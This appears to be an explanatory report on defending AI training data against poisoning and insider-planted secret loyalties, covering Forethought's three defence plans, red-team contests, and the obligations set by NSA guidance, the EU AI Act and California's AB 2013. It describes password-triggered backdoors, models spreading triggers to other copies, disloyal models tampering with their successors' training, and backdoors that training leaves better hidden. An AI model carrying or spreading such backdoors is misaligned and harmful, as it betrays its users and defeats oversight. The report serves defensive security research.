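|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents swaps of widely used models and their prompts | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| Tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way | Yes | No | No |
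| Audits the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggested share of extra research effort | About 40% | About 55% | About 5% |

Forethought worries most about three attacks. In the first, a model pursues a hidden goal all the time. In the second, it pursues the goal only after receiving a password, which an insider could put in a system prompt and affected copies of the model could pass on to other copies. In the third, a password removes the model's safety restrictions, and an insider uses the model to help plant a secret loyalty in its successors. Forethought believes such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, because a disloyal model could then tamper with the training of every later model.

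The percentages apply to research, so a company shouldn't treat them as a security budget. Plan C gets only 5% even though Forethought considers it the most dangerous of the three, because better machine learning can't stop someone from replacing a file. Researchers could still pressure companies to do better by building alarming demonstrations, such as a model that leaks national-security information to a foreign adversary.

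Plan B gets the largest share because it is urgent. Forethought thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time catastrophic poisoning is possible, since very capable AI could help build the tracking systems. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, they may have reached only Plan B. Forethought also expects Plan B to be inadequate eventually and recommends it only as a stopgap, so part of the 55% would go towards measuring the danger rather than removing it. The split is a personal judgement, not a calculation, and comes from what Forethought calls a rough research note.

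For Plans A and B, the research would be a contest. The defenders settle on their filters and audits, and then the attackers try to plant the worst behaviour they can. If the attackers fail, they get permission to add large amounts of data at any point, then a chance to practise against the defences, then access to the model's internals halfway through training. Once an attack works, the attackers keep it unchanged while the defenders look for an answer. If the defenders can't find one, they get an extra security measure, such as keeping the filter's design secret. The results should show which measures are worth adopting.

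Defenders might also gain from acting last. They could train ten passwords of their own into a model, then train them out again and hope that this removes the attacker's password too. Forethought reports no test of this. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments give some reason for doubt, since training against bad behaviour sometimes left the backdoor better hidden.

### Which plan do the laboratories follow?

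In January 2026, Forethought suspected that frontier companies were at Plan C, but cited no survey or inside account as evidence. The laboratories have published only patchy accounts of their own practices. The code approvals and dataset catalogue that Chaudhuri and colleagues described at Google in 2024 are parts of Plans A and B, but the catalogue isn't a complete record if engineers can add data to a training run already in progress.

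OpenAI traced its models' tendency to mention goblins back through training to a reward for one personality. That behaviour arose by accident, so investigating it didn't require records that could withstand an insider trying to hide something.

Developers now also publish summaries of their training data under a California law, AB 2013. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The summary from xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, also names broad categories. A company under any of the three plans could publish a similar list. None of these documents confirms or refutes Forethought's suspicion.

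### Costs and objections

Approvals, access limits and logs slow engineers down. Banerjee and Aarne call these slowdowns "productivity taxes" and say they discourage companies from adopting the controls. They propose research into versions that cause less friction, with government help because they doubt the market will pay for it. Forethought expects AI to do much of the engineering by the time the worst attacks are possible. That would reduce the burden, but a company might then be relying on a compromised model to build the system meant to expose it. Tracking may add little delay even now, judging by the slowdown of 2% to 4% on Xue's largest dataset.

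Keeping filters secret matters a great deal because it stops an attacker from testing poison until some wording gets through. But Banerjee and Aarne warn that splitting the work between isolated teams to protect that secrecy may make the filters worse and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole pipeline. One of those people could be the insider. NSA and its partner agencies also want developers to give customers evidence that their filters work. A developer could provide that evidence and still protect the filter by publishing test results and showing the filter itself only to an outside auditor.

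If the developer deletes everything the filter flags, false alarms remove useful text, and Banerjee and Aarne think that even fairly good filters would make models less capable this way. The developer could instead keep the flagged examples and use them to plan its audits. If several conversations seem to encourage violence on behalf of one politician, auditors can ask the finished model about that politician by name. A false alarm would then lead to a few extra tests rather than the loss of good data. But when the flag is right, this is a poor substitute for deletion, because the model will have trained on the poison, and Lamerton and Roger's auditors usually missed the loyalty even when they had the name.

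Forethought considered the worst attacks beyond the models of January 2026, but it gives three reasons to start on defences early: they take time to develop, experiments can show when the danger is getting close, and companies may need years to build a full record of their data. It also thought that questioning a model at that time could probably expose a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest this was optimistic, at least for a narrow loyalty in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

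The objection also applies only to catastrophic attacks. Hu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to run an attacker's script, and the supplier's planted pairs would require only an ordinary assistant. A company has enough reason to defend against these attacks whether or not a secretly loyal model could seize power.

### What guidance and law require

Official rules mostly oblige developers to describe their data. Far fewer oblige them to look for poison in it.

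The May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners recommends doing both, but it is voluntary. The agencies advise companies to check a dataset for malicious material before taking it in, look for anomalies before each training run, and cancel the run if the database fails its certificate check. They say prescribing exact filtering methods for web-scale data is still impractical. They also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised data. The supplier of the 50,000 pairs could have signed such a certificate honestly, because only the saboteur knew about the poison.

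Two pieces of the agencies' advice now need qualifying. They suggest adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. Five months later, Souly and colleagues showed that extra clean data didn't protect models from a simple backdoor, although it weakens broad attacks such as Phantom Transfer. The agencies also treat a sudden change in performance as a sign of an attack and a gradual one as a sign that the incoming data has changed. But a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

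The guidance builds on the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which divides the life of an AI system into six stages. NSA lists poisoned data as a risk in five of them, from collecting data to monitoring the system in use. NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that covers poisoning. Both NIST documents are voluntary, and neither certifies a dataset as clean.

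Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write a more specific standard, with three levels of protection matched to the attacker. The lowest would defend against attackers with about ten experienced people and up to $1 million, such as criminal groups and disgruntled employees. The highest would defend against a state operation with 1,000 people, several years and nearly $1 billion. Companies could then choose a level, and government buyers could ask for one.

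The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, differently from high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. A summary might show that a developer used a certain web crawl, but it wouldn't show that someone had planted text in it.

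Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice for doing so, according to the European Commission in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A serious risk assessment could well cover poisoning, but a general duty to manage risk leaves a company more freedom than a duty to search its training data would.

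High-risk systems face more specific rules. Article 10 covers the quality of training data, where it came from and how the provider prepared it. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning "where appropriate". This is the clearest legal duty here to look for poisoned data, but it doesn't apply yet. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 allow more time for high-risk systems but don't delay the duties for general-purpose models.

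The high-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for AI in certain regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. In the amending regulation, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Even once the rules apply, a company that fine-tunes an assistant for general use might have no duty under Article 15.

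California's AB 2013, now *Civil Code section 3111*, has applied since 1 January 2026. It lists 12 items for developers to publish, including the sources or owners of their datasets, whether they bought or licensed them, whether they cleaned the data and why, and whether they used synthetic data. It does not require them to look for poison. The company could comply on these points by naming its supplier, stating that it had bought about 50,000 question-and-answer pairs and explaining that it had removed low-quality ones. A small team that fine-tunes an existing model for public use can count as a developer, and the law has no exemption for small companies.

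The law could still change. xAI is suing the state, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports California's reply that the summaries help consumers choose between models. That purpose explains why the law requires so little that would help a security team. Popular AI reports that on 4 March 2026 a judge refused to block enforcement, and that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had published no decision by 28 November. Developers therefore still have to publish the summaries.

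| Rule | Duty to disclose sources | Duty to look for poison | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance | Recommends provenance records and certificates | Recommends checks, without prescribing a method | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Public summary of training content | None specific to poison; the most advanced models need risk assessments | Applies, with enforcement since August 2026 |
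| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Data governance that covers the origin of data | Yes, where appropriate | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's AB 2013 | Public summary covering 12 items | None | Applies, despite a court challenge |

Disclosure also creates a security risk, because an attacker can use a published list of suppliers to choose which companies to infiltrate. This is a reason to keep the names of contractor teams and the details of filters in the internal record, but not a strong reason to hide broad categories such as "licensed data".

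### Where to start

A small team that fine-tunes an open model should first check the examples it adds. Before anyone edits the data, the team should save the original file with its hash and a note of who supplied it, which takes a few minutes. A language model should then read every example, and a person should read the ones it flags. At 300 tokens per pair, the supplier's file would contain 15 million tokens, which a cheap model could manage, and the false alarms would be few enough for one person to review. The supplier's saboteur never needed access to the team's servers, so the team would have been wrong to start with an elaborate system for preventing swaps.

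The team can't check the base model's training data in the same way. NSA advises caution with any base model whose developer gives no assurances about its data, so the team should prefer a model whose developer discloses more. The team should also compare the downloaded files with the developer's published hashes.

A frontier laboratory should first make sure that the models and system prompts it runs are the ones it audited and approved. That means requiring at least two people to approve each release and regularly comparing the running model's hash with that of the approved copy. Banerjee and Aarne suggest enforcing the comparison in hardware, which would make it harder for an intruder on the server to fake. This defence should come first because many people and automated agents may have access to a laboratory's systems, and replacing an approved model would bypass all the laboratory's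 work on training data. Hash checks and approvals also don't depend on unsolved research.

The laboratory should start building a tamper-proof record of its training data at the same time, since that will take longer. It should also keep filtering and auditing, but it can't rely on today's filters to find a few hundred poisoned documents among tens of billions. The record and the stored data would let it run a filter developed in 2028 on everything it trained on in 2027.
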